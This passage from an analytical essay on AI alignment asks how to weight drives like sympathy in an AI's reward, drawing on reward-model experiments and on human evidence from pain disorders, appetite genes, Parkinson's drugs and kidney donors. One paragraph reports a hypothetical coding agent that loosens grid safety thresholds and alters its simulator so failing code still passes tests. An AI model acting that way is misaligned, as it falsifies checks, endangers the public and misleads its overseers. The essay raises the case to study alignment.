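Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over the same range of data, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak reward. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell the two apart, but M itself explained only 57.1 per cent. Slow growth in the peak reward therefore looks well supported, at least when a model supplies the preferences and the system selects among answers it has already written, but they have not yet tested the rule with human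 judges or full reinforcement learning.

### How wide an acceptable range can be

None of these experiments shows what happens when designers change the weight on one term among several. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, tested that directly. They trained more than 500 policies, most of them to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In the main task, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. The reward was

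R = w₁ × bonus − w₂ × distance − w₃ × effort

with a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the finger's distance from it and a penalty for physical effort. The researchers varied one weight at a time.

| Term | Weights tested | Result in the button task |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0 to 100 | Low success at 0 and 0.25; without an effort term, full success from 0.5 to 100 |
| Distance | 0.1 to 10 | Little difference without an effort term |
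| Effort | 0.05 to 20 | Success tended to fall from about 2 upwards; above 10, three of the four ways of measuring effort led to failure |

Selder and colleagues say the distance weights span three orders of magnitude, although the values they list span two. The acceptable range was wide in either case. The bonus also had a wide acceptable range, and increasing it 200-fold left the success rate at 100 per cent. But very large bonuses slowed training, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100.

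The effort term probably behaved differently because it conflicts with the other two. The bonus and the distance penalty both favour a finger on the right button, so the balance between them hardly matters. But the effort penalty is smallest when the arm does nothing. With a large enough weight on effort, some policies left the arm hanging, and others raised it without bending it.

As the effort weight increases from zero, the success rate stays flat and then drops, rather than following an inverted U. Policies with no effort term did very well, and the only sign of too little effort weight was awkward movement, such as pressing the red button with the back of a finger.

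The ranges also depended on the other weights and on the task. Once the reward included certain effort terms, low distance weights that had been harmless could cause failure. In a second task, the finger had to follow a moving target and could earn the bonus at every moment instead of once per trial. Bonus weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well in this task, but a weight of 8, which had worked for the buttons, made the arm less accurate. If the ranges for the two tasks are 0.5 to 100 and 0.125 to 1, they overlap only between 0.5 and 1.

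Selder and colleagues conclude that designers don't need one exact set of weights. But they found the limits of each workable range by testing weights outside it, which took 12 to 72 hours of computing per policy and had no worse consequence.

### Byrnes's argument from two limits

Byrnes relies on a weight curve in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. His hypothetical brain-like AI would have a "sympathy reward", which makes it rewarding to think that a friend feels pleasure and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. He expects that this drive alone would produce a ruthless AI that maximises pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He discusses the problem as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, and the optimist's argument runs as follows:

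1. If the sympathy reward is weak enough, it has no effect on what the AI does.
2. If it is strong enough, it crushes every other motive.
3. So somewhere in between, there should be a range of strengths at which it does something important without crushing everything else.

The pessimist reluctantly grants this, but objects that it isn't airtight and doesn't help much if nobody knows the right setting. Byrnes himself concludes that the balance is possible in principle, but that an AI could fail to strike it in practice.

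The pessimist is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose sympathy has a weight of w, all other motives together have a weight of v, and each side's share of influence over the AI's behaviour is

sympathy: w/(w + v)

other motives: v/(w + v)

Both premises hold, but the range between the limits can be empty, as it was for the bold and timid assistants. If v is 1 and good behaviour needs a share of at least 0.4 for each side, any w between 0.67 and 1.5 works. If it needs at least 0.6 for each side, no weight works, because the shares add up to 1.

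The acceptable range for sympathy, if there is one, can move when a designer strengthens another drive. Doubling v to 2 moves it to between 1.33 and 3, so the designer has to set sympathy again.

Greater capability could also narrow the range. Suppose a more capable AI pursues its stronger motive more single-mindedly, making sympathy's share wᶜ/(wᶜ + vᶜ), where c rises as the AI improves. If v is 1 and each motive needs a share of at least 0.4, w can be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5 when c is 1. That range shrinks to 0.92–1.08 when c is 5 and 0.98–1.02 when c is 20. A weight of 1.3 would pass every test on the weakest AI but fail on the other two.

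It is uncertain whether capability works like this. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks sometimes exploited flawed rewards that smaller ones had not. But Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance in both. Two sizes are too few to settle the matter, and both models were far weaker than the AI Byrnes has in mind.

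### Do strong optimisers always go to extremes?

A broader objection is that strongly optimising any single number tends to produce extremes, however carefully its terms are weighted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of this for fixed objectives that score only outcomes. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout, whereas random changes to the code would probably have done little harm.

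Under their assumptions, a highly capable AI avoids catastrophe only if its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case the first choices prove impossible. Designers can fix any single failure after seeing it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

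The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about others, or nothing about those outside its group. People's preferences are probably more regular than that, and an AI that could learn the regularities would need less information.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designers can supply, there is an objective that, when optimised to some limited level, makes the AI do better than it would by acting blindly. This result concerns an optimisation curve, whereas Byrnes's argument concerns a weight curve. Both have the weakness that they support the existence of a useful middle without locating it.

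Byrnes's closest answer to the objection about extremes is that an AI can also want things other than outcomes. Alongside sympathy, he would include an "approval reward", which rewards the AI when people think well of it. In humans, he argues, such a drive grows into pride in being honest or kind. People can even care how they would look to a cartoon character, and they have no reason to brainwash the character because it doesn't exist. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, so it doesn't apply to this answer.

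The pessimist can reasonably reply that the desire for outcomes could still prevail gradually. An AI that respected social norms but wanted maximum pleasure might nudge the norms toward that goal without ever breaking one. The optimist answers that an AI proud of its norms would notice the pattern and object to it. Neither side has evidence, and Byrnes claims only that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power in certain setups.

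His best evidence is human social instincts, which *Reward Function Design* describes as an apparent existence proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents. Most people feel sympathy, and they don't force others into machines that simulate bliss. This is a good reason to think an acceptable range exists for humans. But humans have human abilities and a full set of human drives, and they live among others strong enough to stop them. An AI might differ in all three respects, and any of these differences could move the range.

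### Inverted-U curves in animals and people

The most famous inverted U in psychology comes from an experiment on mice. In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) taught mice to enter a white box instead of a black one by shocking them whenever they chose the black one. They varied the strength of the shock and the difficulty of telling the boxes apart, and counted how many trials each mouse needed to learn. When the task was easy, stronger shocks sped up learning across the whole range tested. When it was harder, a moderate shock worked best, and the best shock was weaker for the hardest version than for the medium one.

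The shock acted as a penalty for errors, so this experiment is closer to a weight curve than most later ones. But it used only about 40 mice across twelve combinations of shock and difficulty, or roughly three per combination. *Emotionality and the Yerkes–Dodson Law* (Broadhurst, 1957) found a similar pattern in 120 rats. The experimenter held the rats underwater for up to eight seconds before they swam through a submerged maze, and the best holding time was shorter when the task was harder.

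Later writers turned the result into a general law about stress, anxiety or arousal. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes–Dodson: A Law for All Seasons*, traces how they kept changing the quantity on the horizontal axis while citing the same mouse experiment. Popular versions also often leave out the easy task, which showed no inverted U. That result matters for setting weights because it means the best strength of a penalty depended on the task.

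Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, is a second well-known case. *Inverted-U-Shaped Dopamine Actions on Human Working Memory and Cognitive Control* (Cools and D'Esposito, 2011) reviews evidence that both too little and too much dopamine impair working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. In animal experiments, both blocking and overstimulating one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex made working memory worse. In people, drugs that boost dopamine signalling tended to help those with poor working memory and harm those whose memory was already good, as one would expect if the two groups started on opposite sides of the best dopamine level.

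Cools and D'Esposito also argue that no single level of dopamine is best. The level that helps a person hold on to information may differ from the level that helps them switch flexibly to something new, and the best level may vary between parts of the brain.

The human evidence depends partly on an assumption that people with poor working memory have less dopamine to begin with. Small brain-imaging studies had supported this. Van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues (2023), whose team included Cools, tested it in 94 healthy volunteers, a large number for this kind of brain scan. They found no link between working memory and the capacity to make dopamine in the striatum, deep in the brain, and their statistical analysis favoured there being none. This makes a person's memory score a poor guide to which side of the peak they are on, but it doesn't refute the inverted U, which the animal experiments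 support more directly.

The dopamine curve is also an amount curve, since it relates the level of a chemical to performance on a task. Dopamine is involved in learning from reward, but its level in the prefrontal cortex isn't the weight on any particular drive. Evidence that a middle level of dopamine works well is therefore not direct evidence that a middle strength of sympathy would.

### Personality traits and false U-shapes

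Differences in personality look more relevant, because people with a stronger trait may have a stronger drive behind it. Le, Oh and colleagues (2011), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, found that conscientiousness and emotional stability stopped improving job performance beyond a certain level, and that this level was lower in simpler jobs. Grant (2013), in *Rethinking the Extraverted Sales Ideal*, followed 340 call-centre sales staff for three months. Those in the middle of the extraversion scale brought in more revenue than those at either end.

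Studies like these usually look for an inverted U by fitting a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx². If c is negative and the peak falls within the data, researchers often report that too much is harmful. But such a curve must fall after its peak, even if the data only level off.

Suppose performance rises by one point for each point on a trait scale up to 5, then stays at 5 up to a trait score of 10. The best-fitting quadratic through the eleven whole-number scores from 0 to 10 still peaks at about 7.9, then falls from 5.2 to 4.8 at the top of the scale. With enough data, the bend would be statistically significant, even though having more of the trait never lowers performance.

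In *Two Lines*, Simonsohn (2018) proposes a more direct test. It splits the data at a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values. The test finds an inverted U only if the first line slopes upwards, the second slopes downwards, and both slopes are statistically significant. In the example, a break at 5 gives slopes of 1 and 0, so the test correctly finds no harm from too much. With real data, an algorithm chooses the breakpoint to improve the chance of detecting the weaker slope.

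A designer can safely choose a high weight if results level off as the weight increases, but the same choice could be disastrous if results fall.

Larger tests have found less support for the idea that people can be too conscientious. *No Evidence of a Curvilinear Relation Between Conscientiousness and Relationship, Work, and Health Outcomes* (Nickel, Roberts and Chernyshenko, 2019) compared several measures of conscientiousness with a wide range of outcomes. Over the range studied, more conscientious people generally did as well or better. But a survey of ordinary people includes few who are extremely conscientious, so it could easily miss harm that begins at higher levels.

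## Disorders as too little or too much of a drive

Doctors see many of the extreme cases that surveys miss. Some patients seem to have a single drive that is too weak or too strong. Children who can't feel pain bite their own tongues and lips, and people whose appetite never switches off become severely obese. Such cases could show how much harm a drive does at the wrong strength, but only if its strength is what changed, and often something else changed instead.

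### Scales instead of categories

Most psychiatrists diagnose by category. The two main manuals, the American DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD, list symptoms for each disorder, and a patient with enough of them gets the diagnosis. A dimensional model instead places people on continuous scales. It treats depression like blood pressure, which everyone has at some level, and doctors decide what level needs treatment.

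To test which picture fits better, researchers simulate one set of data in which people vary smoothly and another in which they fall into two groups. They then check which simulation looks more like the real data, using an index called the CCFI:

CCFI = D/(D + C)

D is the mismatch with the smooth simulation and C is the mismatch with the two-group one, so a value below 0.5 favours a scale over two groups. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports a value of 0.316 for traits such as a lack of guilt or empathy, which means the mismatch was about twice as large for the two-group simulation as for the smooth one.

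*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) collected 317 results of this kind from 183 articles. Results that favoured a scale outnumbered the others five to one. Six conditions, including autism, alcohol use disorder and problem gambling, still looked as if they might be real categories.

In 2015, a consortium of researchers began to build a full system of scales, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP). McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025) describe its layers in *New diagnosis in psychiatry*. The bottom layer has more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness. The consortium groups dimensions that tend to occur together into clusters, and groups the clusters into six broad spectra. The top layer is one general factor for whatever all mental disorders have in common.

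*The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program* (Ehteshami and Waldman, 2025) checked this structure against the health records of 127,963 Americans. Six correlated dimensions best explained which of 39 diagnoses occurred together: fear, distress, externalizing (such as conduct problems), substance use, thought problems and neurodevelopmental disorders. This broadly resembles HiTOP, and it held up when the researchers split the sample in half. But everyone in the sample had at least one diagnosis, so the result shows how diagnoses cluster but provides little evidence about the transition from health to illness. In *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* (2026), a hierarchy built from answers to individual questions only partly matched HiTOP.

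The US National Institute of Mental Health's Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) is a research framework that starts from normal functions instead of symptoms. *About RDoC* describes disorders in terms of "deviations from normal functions". Researchers choose a function, such as sensitivity to reward or learning about threats, and study it across its full range with questionnaires, behavioural tests and brain measurements. Doctors can't yet use RDoC to diagnose anyone.

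HiTOP has attracted the sharper criticism. *Folk Classification and Factor Rotations* (Haeffel, Jeronimus and colleagues, 2022) compares it to sorting animals by appearance. Whales and sharks both have fins, live in the sea and eat fish, so they would be grouped together, although whales are mammals. Patients with similar symptoms may likewise have different disorders that need different treatments. A later reply to HiTOP's defenders, *HiTOP is Not an Improvement Over the DSM*, adds that no evidence shows patients do better when their clinicians use HiTOP.

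HiTOP's supporters can accept much of the point about causes. *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP*, a summary by the lead author of a paper written with consortium members, describes the system as a map of which symptoms occur together, with no claim about why. Symptoms may share a cause, or they may cause one another, as when worry leads to insomnia, insomnia to fatigue, and fatigue to more worry.

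That makes HiTOP scores a poor measure of drives. One person may eat very little because they are never hungry, and another because they are terrified of gaining weight. Both would score high on restricted eating, but only the first has a weak hunger drive. RDoC comes closer, since sensitivity to reward is part of how drives work. But that sensitivity covers many drives at once, and a brain response or test score isn't the same as a drive's strength.

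According to the same summary, impairment rises roughly in a straight line with symptom severity in most areas studied so far, but McGorry and colleagues expect many inverted-U relationships. These views are compatible because the horizontal axes measure different things. A scale of depressive symptoms counts problems, so a low score is harmless, whereas a scale of appetite or fear measures something useful that a person can have too little of.

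### Sensor, weight or learning

Suppose an injury produces a pain signal of strength s, and the brain gives that signal a weight of w against everything else the person wants. The motive to avoid the injury is then

motive = w × s

A signal of 2 with a weight of 3 gives the same motive as a signal of 3 with a weight of 2, so an observer who sees only how hard a person tries to avoid injury can't tell a weak sensor from a low weight. The fault could also be in learning, because a person may feel an injury and hate it, yet fail to change what they do next time.

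Two further observations help to tell these apart: what the person reports feeling, and whether their other drives work normally.

| What changed | What the person feels | Reaction at the time | Other drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nothing, or pain without injury | Fits the feeling, not the injury | Normal |
| Weight | The injury, accurately | Too weak or too strong | Normal |
| Learning | The injury, accurately | Normal | Later choices go wrong for these too |

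### When the pain signal is wrong

The gene *SCN9A* encodes a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerve cells need to fire. More than 30 known variants disable the channel, and people whose channel is disabled never feel pain. *Functional confirmation that the R1488* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes painless injuries from early infancy, such as bitten tongues and lips. Later in life, according to *Molecular pathophysiology and pharmacology of the voltage-sensing module of neuronal ion channels*, these people feel no pain from fractures, burns, dental extractions or childbirth. Most can't smell either, but their sense of touch is normal, and they can feel vibration and the position of their joints.

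Other variants make the channel too active. It opens at a lower threshold and stays open for longer, as *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* explains. *Co‐Occurrence of SCN9A and PRRT2 Variants in a Patient* (2026) lists three resulting disorders. In the first, erythromelalgia, warmth or exercise sets off burning pain, mostly in the feet. The second causes attacks of severe pain in the rectum, eyes or jaw, usually from infancy. The third, small fibre neuropathy, causes nerve pain that begins in adulthood.

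In both cases the fault is in the sensor, the nerves that carry pain signals towards the brain, so changing the weight wouldn't repair it. If a burn produces a signal of 0, the motive to avoid it is 0 at any weight. Now suppose a burn normally produces a signal of 8 and a warm room produces 0, but in a patient with erythromelalgia they produce 9 and 7. Halving the weight would lower the motives to 4.5 and 3.5. The patient would suffer less, but warmth would still hurt almost as much as a burn, and the motive to avoid burns would be too weak.

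Children without the pain signal get hurt, which shows what pain is for. The overactive channel mostly shows the harm that false alarms do. So the two disorders aren't opposite extremes of a single variable, and neither shows what would happen to a person whose pain signals were accurate but counted for twice as much.

### Pain that does not distress

Pain asymbolia is the closest known case to an accurate signal with almost no weight. Schilder and Stengel described it in 1928 in a patient who could tell sharp from blunt all over her body. When they pricked her, pinched her and struck her with hard objects, she hardly reacted and never tried to get away. Doctors have reported only about 30 cases since then, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*.

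Berthier and colleagues published six such cases in 1988. *Pain suffering and the self* (2024) summarises how these patients behaved. They could feel painful stimuli but didn't pull away, and they showed either no emotion or the wrong one. They didn't seem worried about this and appeared unable to learn to protect themselves.

A weight near zero would explain most of this, including the failure to learn, because a person without the motive has no reason to act differently next time. A general learning fault could also explain that failure, but it would impair lessons unrelated to harm too, such as learning which of two cards wins money. Testing such lessons could therefore separate the two explanations.

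The condition doesn't fully fit the idea of a missing weight on pain, because all six patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. If a weight is missing, it covers danger in general and not just pain. *Pain suffering and the self* describes the experience as detachment, in which damage to the body doesn't seem to matter to the patient. On that account, the change may be in the patient's sense that the body is theirs to protect, which is harder to describe as the weight on one drive.

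Researchers also disagree about the role of the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage there could disconnect the areas that sense pain from those that produce emotion. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who still found pain distressing despite damage on both sides of the brain to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala, all regions that researchers have linked to the unpleasantness of pain. The paper also points out that nobody had replicated the 1988 finding, that Berthier's group tested its patients soon after their strokes, and that the patients' damage often extended beyond the insula.

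These objections weaken Geschwind's explanation more than they do the observations themselves. If even a few of the 30 patients felt pain accurately and didn't mind it, then in humans the weight on pain can be lost while the sensor still works. Thirty cases over nearly a century are very little evidence, though, and some patients couldn't describe their experience well. The woman in the 1928 report, for example, had a language disorder.

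### Appetite in both directions

The *MC4R* gene encodes a receptor in the hypothalamus that helps control eating. *Genetic distribution of selected obesity-related SNVs* (2026) explains that activating the receptor suppresses appetite and makes the body use more energy, while inhibiting it does the opposite. Variants that disable the receptor lead to overeating and can cause severe obesity from early childhood.

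*Human Gain-of-Function MC4R Variants Show Signaling Bias and Protect against Obesity* uses data from the UK Biobank, a large store of health and genetic data from British volunteers. People whose variants weakened the receptor had a higher body mass index on average, and more type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease. People whose variants strengthened it were thinner and had less of both diseases. Obesity can't have caused the variants, because people inherit them.

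Appetite changed in both directions, but only the increase looked like a disorder. A weaker appetite seems to be an advantage in modern Britain, where people have plenty of food, but it might not have been one in a famine. The same setting can be within the acceptable range in one environment and outside it in another.

A stronger appetite could mean that food has more weight, but it could also mean that the brain aims for a higher level of intake. The earlier example of an animal that finds food at a cost can separate these. Let a be the number of portions at which its reward for eating peaks, instead of fixing that number at one. The total reward for eating f portions is then

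R = w(2af − f²) − f

and it is highest at f = a − 1/(2w), as long as w is large enough for the animal to eat at all. Raising w alone never takes the animal past a, but if a rises from 1 to 1.5 and w is 5, it eats 1.4 portions. When food costs no effort, the best amount is simply a, whatever the weight. A free meal therefore reveals the level the animal aims for, and the effort it will make for food reveals the weight.

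The effect of *MC4R* looks more like a change in *a* than in *w*. The receptor belongs to the pathway that responds to leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that signals the body's energy stores to the brain. With a weak receptor, the brain receives a weaker signal that the body has had enough food, which is close to a sensor fault. This is an interpretation, and body mass index can't show whether it is right, because the receptor also changes how much energy the body uses.

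A mutation's effect also depends on the person's other genes. In *The role of polygenic susceptibility to obesity among carriers of pathogenic mutations*, Chami, Preuss and colleagues (2020) examined 59 known mutations. They asked whether the many other genetic differences that each make people slightly heavier or lighter could explain why some carriers stay at a normal body weight.

One gene can also have several effects. *Obesity due to MC4R deficiency is associated with reduced cholesterol* (2025) found that people with a weakened receptor had lower cholesterol and less risk of high blood pressure than other people with the same body mass index. The earlier analysis found that they had a higher rate of coronary disease, but it compared them with people who were thinner on average, so the two results are compatible. Because the gene affects more than appetite, these people's health isn't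 a clean measure of the harm from too much appetite.

### Gambling after a Parkinson's prescription

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors. Some patients then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease* describes these four impulse control disorders and cites the DOMINION study as the main source on how common they are.

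In that study, published in 2010, Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada and found that 13.6 per cent had at least one of the four disorders.

| Disorder | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 5.7% |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5% |
| Two or more of these | 3.9% |

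The rate was 17.1 per cent among patients on a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent among the rest. But DOMINION was cross-sectional, so the researchers assessed each patient at only one point in time and couldn't observe whether the behaviour began after the drug. Doctors may also give agonists to different kinds of patients, such as younger ones. And patients who had already stopped an agonist because of gambling would count among those not taking one.

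Other studies make a causal effect more likely. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found an impulse control disorder in 12.7 per cent of 613 Spanish patients and 1.6 per cent of 179 people without Parkinson's. Among the patients, the risk increased with the dose of agonist. The comparison group is small, with only about three cases, but a dose effect is hard to explain if the drug does nothing. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of these behaviours were more common in people taking an agonist than in people who had stopped.

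The size of the effect is much less certain. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports rates between 2.6 and 34.8 per cent in published studies of Parkinson's patients. In the PRISM survey, about 45 per cent reported at least one impulsive behaviour, from a broader list that included excessive hobbies and compulsive use of Parkinson's medication. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in which behaviours researchers count.

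A change in the weight on one drive doesn't fit these cases, because money, food and sex are different rewards. A drug that strengthened only hunger wouldn't cause gambling. The drug might raise the weights on several drives together, or it might change how people learn from results. One proposed mechanism for the second is that dopamine normally dips when a result is disappointing, and a drug that keeps stimulating the receptors hides the dip. Patients would then learn from wins as usual but less from losses.

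Suppose a bet costs 1 and pays out 5 one time in ten, so the gambler gains 4 or loses 1. The average result is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, and a person who learns equally from wins and losses will come to value the bet at about −0.5. Now let losses have only a fraction k of their normal effect on learning. The learned value V settles where the pull from wins equals the pull from losses:

0.1 × (4 − V) = k × 0.9 × (V + 1)

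With k at 1, V is −0.5. With k at 0.25, V is about +0.54, and the bet feels worth making although it loses as much money as before. V turns positive once k drops below about 0.44, without any change in how much the person likes money.

The calculation shows only that a learning fault could produce gambling. It explains binge eating less directly, because the harms of overeating come later and don't much resemble a lost bet. Some patients also develop punding, in which they repeat purposeless actions for long periods with no obvious drive behind them.

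Most people on agonists never develop a disorder, so something about the patient matters too. In the Spanish study, patients with these behaviours were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before the disease. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, conclude that impulsivity makes the disorders worse but doesn't cause them. Their study can't establish that impulsivity isn't a cause, because it was also cross-sectional and left out patients whose disorders doctors already knew about.

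### Sympathy from psychopathy to kidney donation

Psychopathy involves callousness and a lack of empathy. "We know psychopathy is a spectrum," the neuroscientist Abigail Marsh, who had studied it, told Michigan Public (2024). Her candidates for the opposite end of that spectrum were people who donate a kidney to a stranger. They accept surgical risks such as infection and blood clots for someone they may never meet. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* (2026) cites estimates of more than 1,000 such donations in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022.

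Marsh and colleagues (2014) compared 19 donors with 20 other volunteers. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats and emotions, and it reacted more strongly to fearful faces. *Psychopathy to Altruism* compares these findings with studies of psychopaths, who tend to have a smaller amygdala and weaker reactions to faces. The contrast is striking, but the groups were small, and the donors were scanned after they had donated.

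A stronger reaction to a frightened face could mean that donors notice fear more easily, or that it matters more to them once they notice it. The first would be a difference in the sensor and the second a difference in weight. Tests in which people give up money come closer to measuring a weight. Most people sacrifice less for others as those others become more distant, which psychologists call social discounting and often describe with the formula

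V = A/(1 + kN)

Here N is the social distance of the other person, V is what their gain is worth to the person deciding, A is its value with no discount, and k is how steeply generosity falls with distance. If k is 0.05, a gain for the closest person (N = 1) keeps 95 per cent of its value and a gain for someone at N = 100 keeps 17 per cent. If k is 0.005, the figures are 99.5 and 67 per cent.

Marsh and a colleague gave such a task to 21 donors and 39 other people. The donors discounted the welfare of distant people much less than the others did, according to Georgetown University (2017). As the example shows, a lower k hardly changes how anyone treats close friends. Donors may therefore differ from other people more in how far their sympathy reaches than in how strong it is.

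Later work supports this. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* reports that donors cared more than others about harm and suffering and scored lower on psychopathy, but placed no less importance on loyalty to their own group. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (2023) covers 554 people, of whom 347 had performed rare acts of self-sacrifice, including heroic rescues and organ donation. These altruists were less inclined than the comparison group to be overwhelmed by other people's suffering. One would expect the reverse if their sympathy were simply an extreme form of feeling pain at the pain of others.

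Heroes also fit the single scale poorly. *Psychopathy and Pride* found, as several earlier studies had, that people who reported more heroic behaviour also tended to report more antisocial behaviour. Running into a burning building takes fearlessness, which can also help a criminal. Donating a kidney depends less on fearlessness, because it usually follows long deliberation. Heroism therefore comes from at least two traits, and a person can be high in fearlessness without being high in sympathy.

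### Must the high end be harmful?

So far, people who donate a kidney to a stranger don't seem to show harm from too much sympathy, though they should be among the first to show it if too much sympathy were always harmful. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues studied 59 donors and each donor's closest friend or relative. The friends and relatives didn't report worse relationships, and they were about as altruistic as the donors. In a British study that followed donors over time, those who gave to strangers did as well as those who gave to loved ones, according to King's College London's *Kidney donors who give to strangers do just as well*.

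Transplant centres turn some volunteers away, though, and people who would give away anything to anyone, or whose wish to donate comes from a mental illness, are unlikely to pass the screening. The donors are therefore a sample of very generous people who are otherwise doing well. Their close friends are similarly generous, which may protect their relationships. A donor married to someone who resented the generosity wouldn't have that protection.

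Research on pathological altruism seems to suggest the opposite. *Helper Syndrome and Pathological Altruism in nurses* defines it as a tendency to promote another person's welfare with bad consequences for that person or oneself. *When helping hurts* (2025) uses the narrower term "compulsive helping" for repeated or excessive helping that harms the helper, and describes the evidence on extreme helpfulness as limited.

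Both definitions include the harm, so a researcher who uses either one to select helpers will find harm in every case, however rare it is among very sympathetic people. Marsh's approach avoids this problem by selecting people for a generous act and then checking how they are doing.

Harmful helping may also come from other drives. *Healthy Selfishness and Pathological Altruism* discusses people who help in order to control what others think of them. It also discusses the psychoanalyst Anna Freud's idea that some people satisfy their own wishes through someone else. Writers' examples of harmful helping range from codependency to suicide attacks and genocide. Loyalty to one group, obedience and hatred of another group seem likelier causes of genocide than an excess of sympathy for everyone.

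The kidney donors are the better evidence, and they count against the claim that strong sympathy for strangers must do harm. But they can't show that sympathy has no upper limit, because they all still had hunger, fear, attachment to their families and concern for their own lives, and each gave only one kidney.

### From a disorder to a number

The genetic cases give the clearest evidence about the direction of cause, because the genetic change came before the symptoms and its effects appeared in many unrelated people. They also give a rough idea of tolerance. People normally lose all feeling of pain only if both copies of *SCN9A* are faulty, but a single overactive copy can cause the severe pain disorders. One working copy doesn't necessarily produce half the pain signal, though, so we can't convert these numbers of gene copies into a range of tolerable reward weights.

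The effect of a change in one drive depends on the other drives, on the environment and on how the person learns. Some people with an obesity mutation stay thin, for example, and most patients on dopamine agonists never develop a compulsion.

None of this yields a numerical weight, and the DOMINION figures show why. Suppose that people's underlying tendency towards compulsive behaviour follows a bell curve, and that a disorder begins above a fixed threshold. Of the patients not taking the drug, 6.9 per cent are above the threshold, which places it 1.48 standard deviations above their average. Of those taking it, 17.1 per cent are above the threshold, which places it 0.95 standard deviations above theirs. If the two groups were otherwise alike and equally spread out, the drug would have shifted the average by about 0.53 standard deviations.

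This estimate is in standard deviations of a tendency that nobody has measured directly. The same shift could come from stronger drives, weaker self-control or poorer learning from losses. Even if the whole shift came from one drive, we couldn't tell from half a standard deviation how much weight that drive has relative to hunger, pain or sympathy.

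## Whether human variation can guide an AI's weights

Most people aren't patients, but they still differ in how much they mind other people's suffering or want other people's approval. Some of them turn out much better than others. If their drives explain why, then ordinary personality differences might help designers choose an AI's weights. The argument has three premises:

1. People differ partly because their drives differ in strength.
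2. Those differences show which settings produce which adult conduct.
3. An AI with corresponding reward terms would respond to its settings in a similar way.

If all three hold, how strong each drive is in people who turn out well indicates an acceptable range for the AI's weights. Byrnes's research plan depends on something close to this argument, though he hasn't put it in this form and doesn't claim that anyone can derive weights from a personality test.

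*My AGI safety research*, its author's review of 2025, takes the fact that at least a few humans turn out wise and kind as proof that giving an AI something like human social instincts could work in principle. It argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs presumably can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we do.

Some humans make things worse, so Byrnes wants to know why adults turn out so differently. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he compares a person's genes to an AI's source code and the adult's dispositions to the trained model. He plans to reconcile the large literature on personality with his own theory of social drives. He hopes to learn, for example, why one person seeks the truth and another tells people what they want to hear. He says that this detailed understanding doesn't exist yet.

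An existence proof shows only that some setting worked at least once. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes reports that genes typically account for about half of the variation in adult traits within rich countries. Suppose kindness follows a bell curve and identical twins' scores correlate at 0.5. If one twin is 2 standard deviations kinder than average, the other will on average be 1 standard deviation kinder, with about a 12 per cent chance of being at least as kind as the first. So a perfect copy of a very kind person's genes, raised as a human, would usually produce someone less kind. Some of that gap comes from error in the tests. Designers could train several AIs and keep the best, but only if they could tell which one was best.

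### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes set out his theory of social drives in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and developed it in *Social drives 1* (2025). He proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem rewards or punishes people according to what they believe others are feeling. In his theory, the effect depends on whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. Nobody has yet identified the circuit in a brain.

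| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
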